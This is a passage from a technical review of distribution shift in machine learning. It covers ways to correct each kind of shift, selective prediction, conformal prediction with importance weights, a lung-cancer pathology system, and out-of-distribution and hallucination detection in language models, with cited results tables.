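If the cause of a covariate shift is known, the correction may be simple, such as reversing a change in brightness. Another option is to update the network's normalization statistics. Many image networks contain layers that subtract a stored mean from each activation and divide by a stored standard deviation. Recomputing these values on images from a new scanner can cancel the scanner's effect.

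This correction can make predictions worse if prevalence has changed, because that also moves the average embedding. In the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 10, subtracting 2 from every embedding would undo the scanner's effect. If prevalence had risen instead, the same subtraction would move the clusters to −2 and 8, away from where they were when the last layer was trained. Scanning the same patients on both machines avoids the problem, because it keeps prevalence fixed.

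Retraining on reweighted old examples can work where old and new inputs overlap, but only if the old labels are still right. After a concept shift, it would train the network on outdated answers, so new labels are necessary.

New labels can also cause the problem. Fernández-Narro and colleagues simulated 96,000 records of tests for diabetes in pregnancy, with frequent coding errors in the first two years. Many patients recorded as diabetic in those years had low fasting glucose, and models trained on the early records did badly on later ones. Staff who find such errors should correct the codes before anyone retrains a model on them.

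When inputs belong to a new class, neither rescaling nor image correction can help, because the network has no output for that class. A person has to handle these cases until there are enough labelled examples to add the class.

### Population change or a fault in the data pipeline

A change in the recorded inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. Its main example is a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service.

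If subscribers listen less, more of them will probably leave, and the model may need retraining or recalibration. But the data can look much the same if the software fails to match subscribers with their listening records and fills in zeros, even though the subscribers are as loyal as before. In that case, the solution is to fix the matching, because a model retrained on the false zeros might fail again once the matching was fixed.

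The fault also breaks importance weighting's assumption that p(y|x) stays the same for the recorded inputs. A recorded zero used to be a strong sign that someone would leave, and now it often isn't. The researchers measured how much error this caused in estimates of the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming a population change | Assuming a recording fault |
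|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong cause was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both had changed, either single explanation was worse too.

Their method therefore reproduces both changes on old labelled data:

1. Use the pipeline's own records, such as the share of failed matches, to identify the fault.
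2. Introduce the same fault into the old data.
3. Weight the old examples to match the new population, using only features that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model and measure its performance.
5. Repeat without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help.

When data were missing in the streaming example, the method's average error in F1 was 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. The size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one week, a failed match affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, while a changed payment code did the most damage. In another week, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

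These experiments used tabular data with simulated faults, and most assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in a week when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. For images, the equivalent test is to run old labelled X-rays through the new software and see whether accuracy falls.

Real data can contain both kinds of change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues analysed embeddings of notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in Spain. The embeddings changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service adopted new protocols and a new system for storing information. Models trained only on the earliest notes did worst on later ones. Every model did unusually well in 2020. The researchers attribute this to the COVID-19 lockdown, which reduced the variety of emergencies.

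### Answering only when a score passes a threshold

While the cause is unknown, a network can answer the inputs it is likely to get right and leave the rest to people. This is selective prediction, and two quantities describe it:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective error = wrong answers / inputs answered

If a network answers 700 of 1,000 inputs and gets 14 of those 700 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective error is 2%. A stricter threshold for answering usually lowers both.

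A confidence threshold chosen on old data may not keep the error low after a shift. Suppose a network answers whenever its confidence is at least 75%. After the shift, it would still diagnose pneumonia with 76% confidence in patients with either of the two lung shadows, but its error rate on them would rise from 24% to 66% with no change in coverage.

Adding an embedding distance to the softmax confidence might help, since a distance can reveal unfamiliar inputs that the network is confident about. Gogulapati (2026) tested this in *ShiftGuard* with a ResNet-18 that was 93% accurate on CIFAR-10. A logistic regression combined several scores, including the distance from each embedding to the centre of its predicted class and the entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes.

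| Score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.3% |
| Entropy | 92.3% |
| Both of these | 92.4% |
| Both, plus distance | 88.1% |
| Distance alone | 82.2% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse and reduced the number of answers the system could give under a statistical limit on its error rate. With a 5% limit and 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, the network could answer 84.8% of test images using entropy, compared with 80.6% using all three signals.

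With 250 labelled images, neither distance nor the three-signal score could meet the limit. Because the study corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, a threshold had to accept at least 171 images without an error to guarantee an error rate below 5%. A score fails this test if it ranks even a few errors among the safest images.

However, Gogulapati used one network, a simple distance and only ordinary images. Softmax confidence should do well on such images because it is close to calibrated. It may be less well calibrated under covariate shift, so distance could help more.

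Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, tested combinations under covariate shift and report consistent improvements over existing scores on image and language tasks. They start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best possible score is a ratio:

score = p(x | the prediction is right) / p(x | the prediction is wrong)

Softmax confidence ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio if it is calibrated. One of their distance scores estimates the ratio from nearest neighbours:

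distance score = log(distance to wrongly classified training examples) − log(distance to correctly classified ones)

They then add a multiple of a logit-based score. Their distance measures whether an input resembles the network's past mistakes, while Gogulapati's measures only whether it is unusual for its class. This could explain part of the difference in results, though the test data also differed.

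A weak point of the theory is that the ratio covers all the data the network receives, including shifted data, but the method estimates it from training data alone. If the network makes almost no mistakes on its training data, there are also few misclassified examples to measure distances to.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) reports that rejecting inputs with unfamiliar embeddings raised accuracy on the rest. However, an embedding distance is only worth adding if it outperforms softmax confidence when both accept the same fraction of inputs. The best evidence under covariate shift favours combining the two. But the result on ordinary images shows that a poorly chosen distance can do harm, so it is worth comparing the combination with confidence alone on labelled images from a known shift.

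Rescaling for label shift also affects selective prediction, because it raises confidence in some classes and lowers it in others. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on retinal photographs. On one dataset, rescaling improved the ranking for every system. On another, it worsened the ranking for six of eight systems when they chose only among classes shared with their training data.

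### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. A common version has three steps:

1. For each of n labelled calibration examples that the network hasn't seen, compute 1 − probability of the true class.
2. Sort these scores and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the acceptable share of misses.
3. For a new input, include every class for which 1 − probability is at or below the threshold.

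With 99 examples and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. For the X-ray with probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, the set contains "healthy" and "pneumonia".

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the sets contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the network is. (This percentage is also called coverage, but it is different from the share of inputs answered.) The guarantee doesn't apply to each group separately, so if the sets miss more often for children than for adults, average coverage falls when children become more common, just as accuracy did in the earlier example.

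Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples with the density ratio w(x) used in importance weighting:

share of example i = w(x_i) / [sum of w(x_j) over all calibration examples + w(x)]

The threshold becomes the smallest score at which the shares of the calibration examples at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The remaining share belongs to the new input, whose score is treated as infinite. This share is w(x) divided by the total weight of the calibration examples and the new input. If it exceeds α, the set includes every class. With α = 10% and 99 examples whose weights add up to 99, this happens when the new input's weight is above 11. The method therefore abstains on inputs that are much more common now than in the calibration data.

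One test of the method used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, where the task was to predict a range of values instead of a set of classes. The target was for the ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without weighting, coverage was 90.2% when there was no shift and 82.2% when there was one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. But the data had only five input features, and one of the two models used to estimate the weights had exactly the right mathematical form.

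*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same approach for label shift, where each class k has weight q(k) / p(k), the ratio used to rescale probabilities. Mistaking one shift for the other gives the wrong weights, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What is lost when the weights come from an embedding

Weights computed from embeddings can correct for a change in p(z), but the guarantee holds only if p(y|z) also stays the same. In the example of the two lung shadows, suppose a hospital accepts prediction sets that miss the right answer for up to 30% of these patients. In the calibration data, 76% of them have pneumonia, so the set "pneumonia" meets that target. After the patient mix changes, the embeddings have the same distribution as before, so every weight is 1 and the set is still "pneumonia", but it now contains the right answer for only 34% of patients.

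Weights computed from the images would have prevented this. Shadow a has become a quarter as common and shadow b four times as common, so their weights are 1/4 and 4. With these weights, pneumonia accounts for only 34% of the weighted calibration examples, so the prediction set grows to include both pneumonia and healthy.

Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, give a general formula for this error. Their method fixes the size of the set and estimates how often it will miss the right answer. Given a large enough sample, and under some conditions, the error of the estimate is:

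error = effect of wrong weights on the missed examples − rise in the miss rate among inputs with the same representation

In the lung example, the weights are right for the embeddings, so the first term is zero. The miss rate rises from 24% to 66%, so the estimate is 42 points too low. Measuring the second term requires new labels or weights for the full inputs.

A richer representation isn't always better, because its weights are harder to estimate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Meghrazi and Li compared weights from embeddings with weights from the network's sorted class scores, which contain less information. The class scores gave a better estimate in 71 of 90 settings, but their estimate was still too low in 62 of the 90. Estimates with either kind of weight understated the total miss rate by at least 21% where a classifier could almost perfectly separate clean from corrupted embeddings.

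Estimated weights can also fail even when no information is lost. On a dataset of dried-bean measurements, the method of Tibshirani and colleagues exceeded its allowed miss rate by at most 0.2 points with the true weights. With weights estimated from the same measurements, it exceeded the rate by up to 16.4 points when the new data contained more hard-to-classify beans. Calibrating the classifier used to estimate the weights made them more accurate on average but made Meghrazi and Li's estimate worse, because that estimate depends on the weights of the missed examples.

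One response is to use weighting only where old and new data overlap. *KMM-CP* (2026) chooses weights that make the old data resemble the new and, in one version, keeps only about half of the new inputs. The main terms in its error bound are the MMD that remains between the datasets after weighting and 1/√(effective sample size). For the 1,000 X-rays in the earlier example, the second term is about 0.05 when the effective sample size is 360 and 0.16 when it is 40. Leaving out inputs with little overlap can reduce both terms, but people must handle those inputs.

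### TRUECAM, a system for lung cancer slides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, combine several of these responses in a system called TRUECAM. It examines microscope slides to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its main parts are:

1. An SNGP network, whose constraints on distance are meant to keep unusual inputs apart from familiar ones in the embedding. Its last layer also estimates uncertainty.
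2. A filter that removes ambiguous parts of a slide. In one version, it groups small image tiles into three clusters by their embeddings and discards the cluster in which the two cancers are most mixed.
3. An OOD detector that rejects whole slides before diagnosis.
4. Conformal prediction. If the set contains both cancers, the system abstains and a pathologist decides.

The researchers used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), 1,306 from CPTAC, another public collection, and 3,123 from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. In TCGA test sets of 89 patients, an ordinary Inception-v3 network misclassified 14 on average. With TRUECAM and a 95% target, the system misclassified fewer than 4 on average and abstained on about 15.

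The 95% target applies to all patients, including those for whom the system abstains. A set with both cancers always contains the right one, so every miss is among the definite answers. If 40 of 100 patients got both labels and 5 sets missed the right one, the error rate among definite answers would be 5 in 60, or about 8%.

To test OOD detection, the researchers mixed cancer slides with an equal number of slides of normal lung tissue. Without the detector, the prediction sets contained the right answer for 47.7% of slides. This is very close to the expected 47.5%, since the sets should be right for 95% of the cancer slides and for none of the normal slides, which show neither type of cancer. The result shows that conformal prediction can't handle a new class by itself.

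With a threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides, the figure rose to 93.1%, but the detector also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. If only 10 of 1,000 slides were normal, it would catch about 10 of them and reject about 130 cancer slides. Conformal risk control then enlarges the prediction sets to allow for normal slides that the detector misses. This brought coverage close to 95% for every mixture tested, but led to more abstentions.

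Which score worked best for the detector depended on the network. With the specialized network, Inception-v3, a score based on average softmax confidence had an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 91.0% for SNGP's distance-aware uncertainty. The SNGP uncertainty did better with features from two large, general pathology encoders, with an AUROC of 98.3% against 96.7% for UNI and 99.3% against 85.4% for CONCH.

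Normal tissue is a new class, so testing on it provides little evidence about covariate shift. The move from TCGA to CPTAC is a closer test. Rejecting the CPTAC slides that looked least familiar improved accuracy on the rest, but the researchers don't know what caused the difference between the collections. For the prediction sets, they recalibrated the system with labelled data from 100 CPTAC patients. In the Hong Kong test, they trained the models on part of that hospital's own data, so the good results show that the method works at another site but don't show that a finished model transfers to it.

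Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested how pathologists would use or override the system. To have the same basis for the guarantee, a hospital that adopted it would need labelled local cases, as the researchers did for CPTAC.

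## Applying the distinction to language models

Suppose a phone company uses a language model to sort complaints into three groups: billing, delivery and faulty phones. All four kinds of shift can affect it:

- **Covariate shift:** The company opens a chat channel, and complaints that used to arrive as letters now arrive as short messages full of abbreviations. A person would still sort each one the same way.
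- **Label shift:** A courier strike triples the share of delivery complaints, which read much as they did before.
- **Concept shift:** The company moves disputes about delivery charges from the billing team to the delivery team, so the same complaint now has a different right answer.
- **New-class shift:** After a data breach, customers complain about stolen personal details, which fit none of the three groups.

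The sorter is a classifier, so the definitions apply to it unchanged. Deciding what to compare new complaints with is harder, as is deciding what counts as a label for models that write text.

### Choosing a reference and a label

Language models are trained on much of the web, and their developers often keep the data secret. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adds that the data are too large to summarize and so varied that a small sample could be misleading. Even full access might not help, because a model can perform badly on parts of its own training data (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025, *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*).

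The builder of a detector therefore has to choose a reference set, such as the data used to fine-tune the model or 5,000 complaints that staff have checked. An input is then out-of-distribution if it differs from the reference set, even if it resembles the training data. A Spanish complaint would be far from an English reference set even if the model was trained on a lot of Spanish and sorted the complaint correctly. The embeddings also depend on the instructions in the prompt, so the company must recompute the reference embeddings whenever it changes those instructions or updates the model.

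The label can be a class, the next token (a word or part of one) or a whole answer. For the next token, the last layer is a linear classifier over a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens, so logits and softmax work as before. New classes rarely arise, because the model can spell new words with existing tokens. Whole answers can be right or wrong, but there is no fixed list of them, so label shift is hard to define. Concept shift is still possible, as when the chief executive leaves and the right answer to "Who runs the company?" changes.

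Hidden-layer scores also require access to the hidden layers, which closed models don't expose. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids these scores partly for that reason. A company that uses a closed model could still run a separate open encoder on the complaints, but this would show only that the complaints had changed, not how the closed model represents them.

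### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which do not. In a review, "best" is a semantic feature, while "movie" and "book" are background features. A background shift is therefore a kind of covariate shift, while their main examples of semantic shift involve new classes.

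If the two parts are independent and the background has the same distribution in every class, the background cancels out of Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) ∝ p(semantic features|y) p(y)

Softmax confidence should then miss background shifts, while a model of the whole text should detect them. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned one language model to classify texts and another to predict each next word. They scored each text by the first model's confidence and by the second's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. The table shows AUROCs for some of the 14 pairs of datasets.

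| Training data | New data | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | New classes |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% | New classes |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
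| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. But perplexity also distinguished the Yelp reviews from the training data almost perfectly, even though the classifier was slightly more accurate on the reviews. Confidence barely distinguished them, which is a failure at detecting shift but reasonable for detecting errors.

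Perplexity can fail to detect repetitive out-of-distribution text, because language models predict repetition easily. When the new texts contained "and true is true" five times in a row, perplexity's AUROC fell to 19.6%, so it usually ranked them as more normal than ordinary texts.

### Selective generation

A model that writes text can also abstain when its output is likely to be poor, which is called selective generation. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested it on a summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles and an English–French translator. They averaged the final-layer vectors of all input tokens to get an input embedding, and did the same for the output. Since the texts have no classes, they adapted relative Mahalanobis distance as follows:

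score = distance from the training texts − distance from general web text

Each distance is a Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian. For the summarizer, the researchers fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 examples from each source.

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the output score had an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 42.4% for perplexity. The summarizer sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The translator's input score failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 38.9%. Almost half of the distinct words in those texts also appeared in the training data, which may have made the texts look similar to that data.

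People then rated 100 summaries from each of four sources: BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The next table shows how well each score predicted the ratings, measured by Kendall's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the score ranks the summaries in the same order as the ratings, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
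| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost no help in identifying bad BBC summaries. It became useful when the sources were mixed, probably because it separated the kinds of text the model summarized well from those it summarized badly. With the combined score, the system rejected Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all the news articles until it was rejecting more than 30% of inputs.

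A single Gaussian can describe text embeddings poorly. *Rainproof* (2022) found that the embeddings of a translation model's inputs formed several clusters, so their average may lie in an empty region between them. Choosing a reference is also harder for a general-purpose model than for the two models Ren and colleagues tested, which each had a known training set for their task.

### When fine-tuning removes the separation

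Fine-tuning can destroy the information that a distance score needs. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the language model RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning it to classify texts. The table shows FPR@95 (lower is better).

| Reference data | New data | What differs | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Topic and task | 0.0% | 28.5% |
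| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Style and length | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | Classes | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The pretrained model put all the newsgroup posts in one tight cluster, with an average angle of only 1.5 degrees between the centres of different classes. One round of fine-tuning increased this angle to 91 degrees. Texts from another source could then fall in the gaps between the class clusters, where they were harder to distinguish from the reference data. But fine-tuning made new classes from the same source easier to distinguish, because their pretrained embeddings had overlapped with those of the known classes. Fine-tuning the image encoder DINOv2 led to the same trade-off.

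Freezing RoBERTa and training only a new last layer preserves its embeddings, but accuracy was only 61%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Stopping fine-tuning early is a partial solution. With one training method, the AUROC for detecting RTE was 95.5% after one round and 91.9% after ten. Another option, as with images, is to run one detector on a pretrained copy of the model and another on the fine-tuned version.

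Later accounts differ on whether fine-tuning helps or harms detection. *Trust The Typical* (2026) calls it a paradox that the fine-tuning needed for a task damages the structure needed for detection. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a study in which large language models detected out-of-distribution inputs well without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on in-distribution data could improve them. These accounts can both be true because the effect of fine-tuning depends on the kind of shift.

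### Distance as a sign of a wrong answer

Recent work mostly tests whether wrong answers can be detected from hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. This is failure detection, and unusual inputs cause only some failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists out-of-distribution prompts as a cause of errors, along with problems that are too hard to compute and falsehoods in the training data. For example, a model may repeat a popular misconception when answering an ordinary question.

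Simple distances performed poorly in the broadest comparison. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 scores on four tasks and three models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. The researchers suggest that a false answer need not have an unusual representation, since it comes from the same model as the true ones. No score was reliable in every combination. In one, answer length predicted errors better than any uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 75%.

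Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that distances based on one averaged embedding per answer were usually no better than chance. They got better results by changing both the reference and the unit of measurement:

1. Collect the model's answers to training questions, and keep the token embeddings from the correct ones.
2. For each token of a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance to this reference at every layer.
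3. Average the distances over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
4. Use a linear regression to predict the quality of the answer from these numbers and the probability of the whole answer.

Each method's score measures how much a system improves by rejecting its least certain answers first, where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible improvement. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method combining relative distances with the answer's probability scored 0.82 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, compared with 0.41 for the probability alone. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, the two were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.69. Distance alone scored only 0.39 on TriviaQA, so it was useful there only when combined with the probability. The combined method increased computing time by less than 8%, while methods that compare several sampled answers increased it by at least 315%.

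Results also vary by test in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025). In one comparison, density scores from hidden states had AUROCs of 80% to 81%, about the same as the 81% for maximum softmax probability. In another, density scores reached 81% to 83%, compared with 65% for maximum softmax probability.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues avoid the need for a reference set by measuring how close the model is to choosing a different token:

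distance to token c = (logit of the chosen token − logit of c) / ‖w_chosen − w_c‖

Here w_c contains the last layer's weights for token c. The score averages this distance over the alternatives and divides the result by the embedding's distance from the average training embedding. Since that average is unknown, the researchers replace it with the point where the logits vary least. In Llama 3.2 3B, this point is the origin, so the score depends only on the embedding's direction.

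On commonsense questions, the score had an AUROC of 69.2% when it used the 1,000 most likely alternatives, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. The score measures uncertainty between tokens, so this result doesn't show that wrong answers lie far from familiar ones.

### When the topic or style changes

A score that learns from labelled answers may learn patterns specific to their topic. To check for this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained their regression on every dataset except the one they tested it on. The next table uses the same 0-to-1 scale. The "hybrid" score combines the answer's probability with the distances in a different way.

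| Test data | Answer probability | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets | Hybrid, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

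The regression did worse than the answer's probability on unfamiliar datasets of medical questions and misconceptions. The hybrid was safer, but clearly beat the probability only on SciQ and MMLU. The results for summaries depend on the quality measure. With one based on word overlap, the regression scored 0.21 on unfamiliar data and the answer's probability scored 0.45.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies models that judge whether their own programs are correct. It uses probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict from a hidden state whether the judgement is right. Probes show whether the hidden states contain a signal that transfers, though they are not distance scores. One version uses only six directions, chosen because swapping them between two programs also swaps the model's judgements. The table shows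 AUROCs for probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on and on another kind.

| Model | Score | Same programming language | Another language | Same benchmark | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 64.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 76.1% | 66.8% | 69.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Six-direction probe | 75.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 48.5% |
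| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 77.4% | 66.8% | 82.9% | 47.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Six-direction probe | 71.3% | 64.6% | 69.5% | 59.9% |

The probes lost part of their advantage when the programming language changed. When the task changed from algorithmic puzzles to practical programs that use software libraries, the ordinary probes did no better than chance. With Qwen, the six-direction probe lost less than the ordinary one when the programming language changed, but with gpt-oss it had no such advantage in absolute accuracy.

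These were not pure covariate shifts, since 42% of Qwen's Python programs were correct, compared with only 24% of its C++ programs. Much of the probes' signal also came from recognizing problems on which the model's judgements were unreliable. Among programs written for the same problem in a new language, the probes' AUROC for Qwen was only about 62%.

### What carries over from image classifiers

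The mathematical results apply to a language model whenever it computes its embedding from the text in a fixed way. For example, a courier strike that changes only how common delivery complaints are won't change the embedding of any complaint, and reassigning a group of complaints to another team won't change the unlabelled data.

Experiments on text also support three findings. General pretrained embeddings detect a new source well, while fine-tuned ones are better at detecting new classes from the same source. A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well may detect errors poorly. Directions learned from one kind of shift may be useless for another, as with the image detectors trained on corrupted photographs.

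The evidence on wrong answers comes from open models with at most about 30 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest models. None of these language studies tests the procedure that separates label shift from covariate shift by matching class proportions and comparing embeddings again. The procedure could work for a complaint sorter, which has a fixed list of classes, but not directly for a model that writes free-form answers. The studies also do not establish whether weighting by embeddings can preserve conformal prediction's guarantees when a text's style changes.
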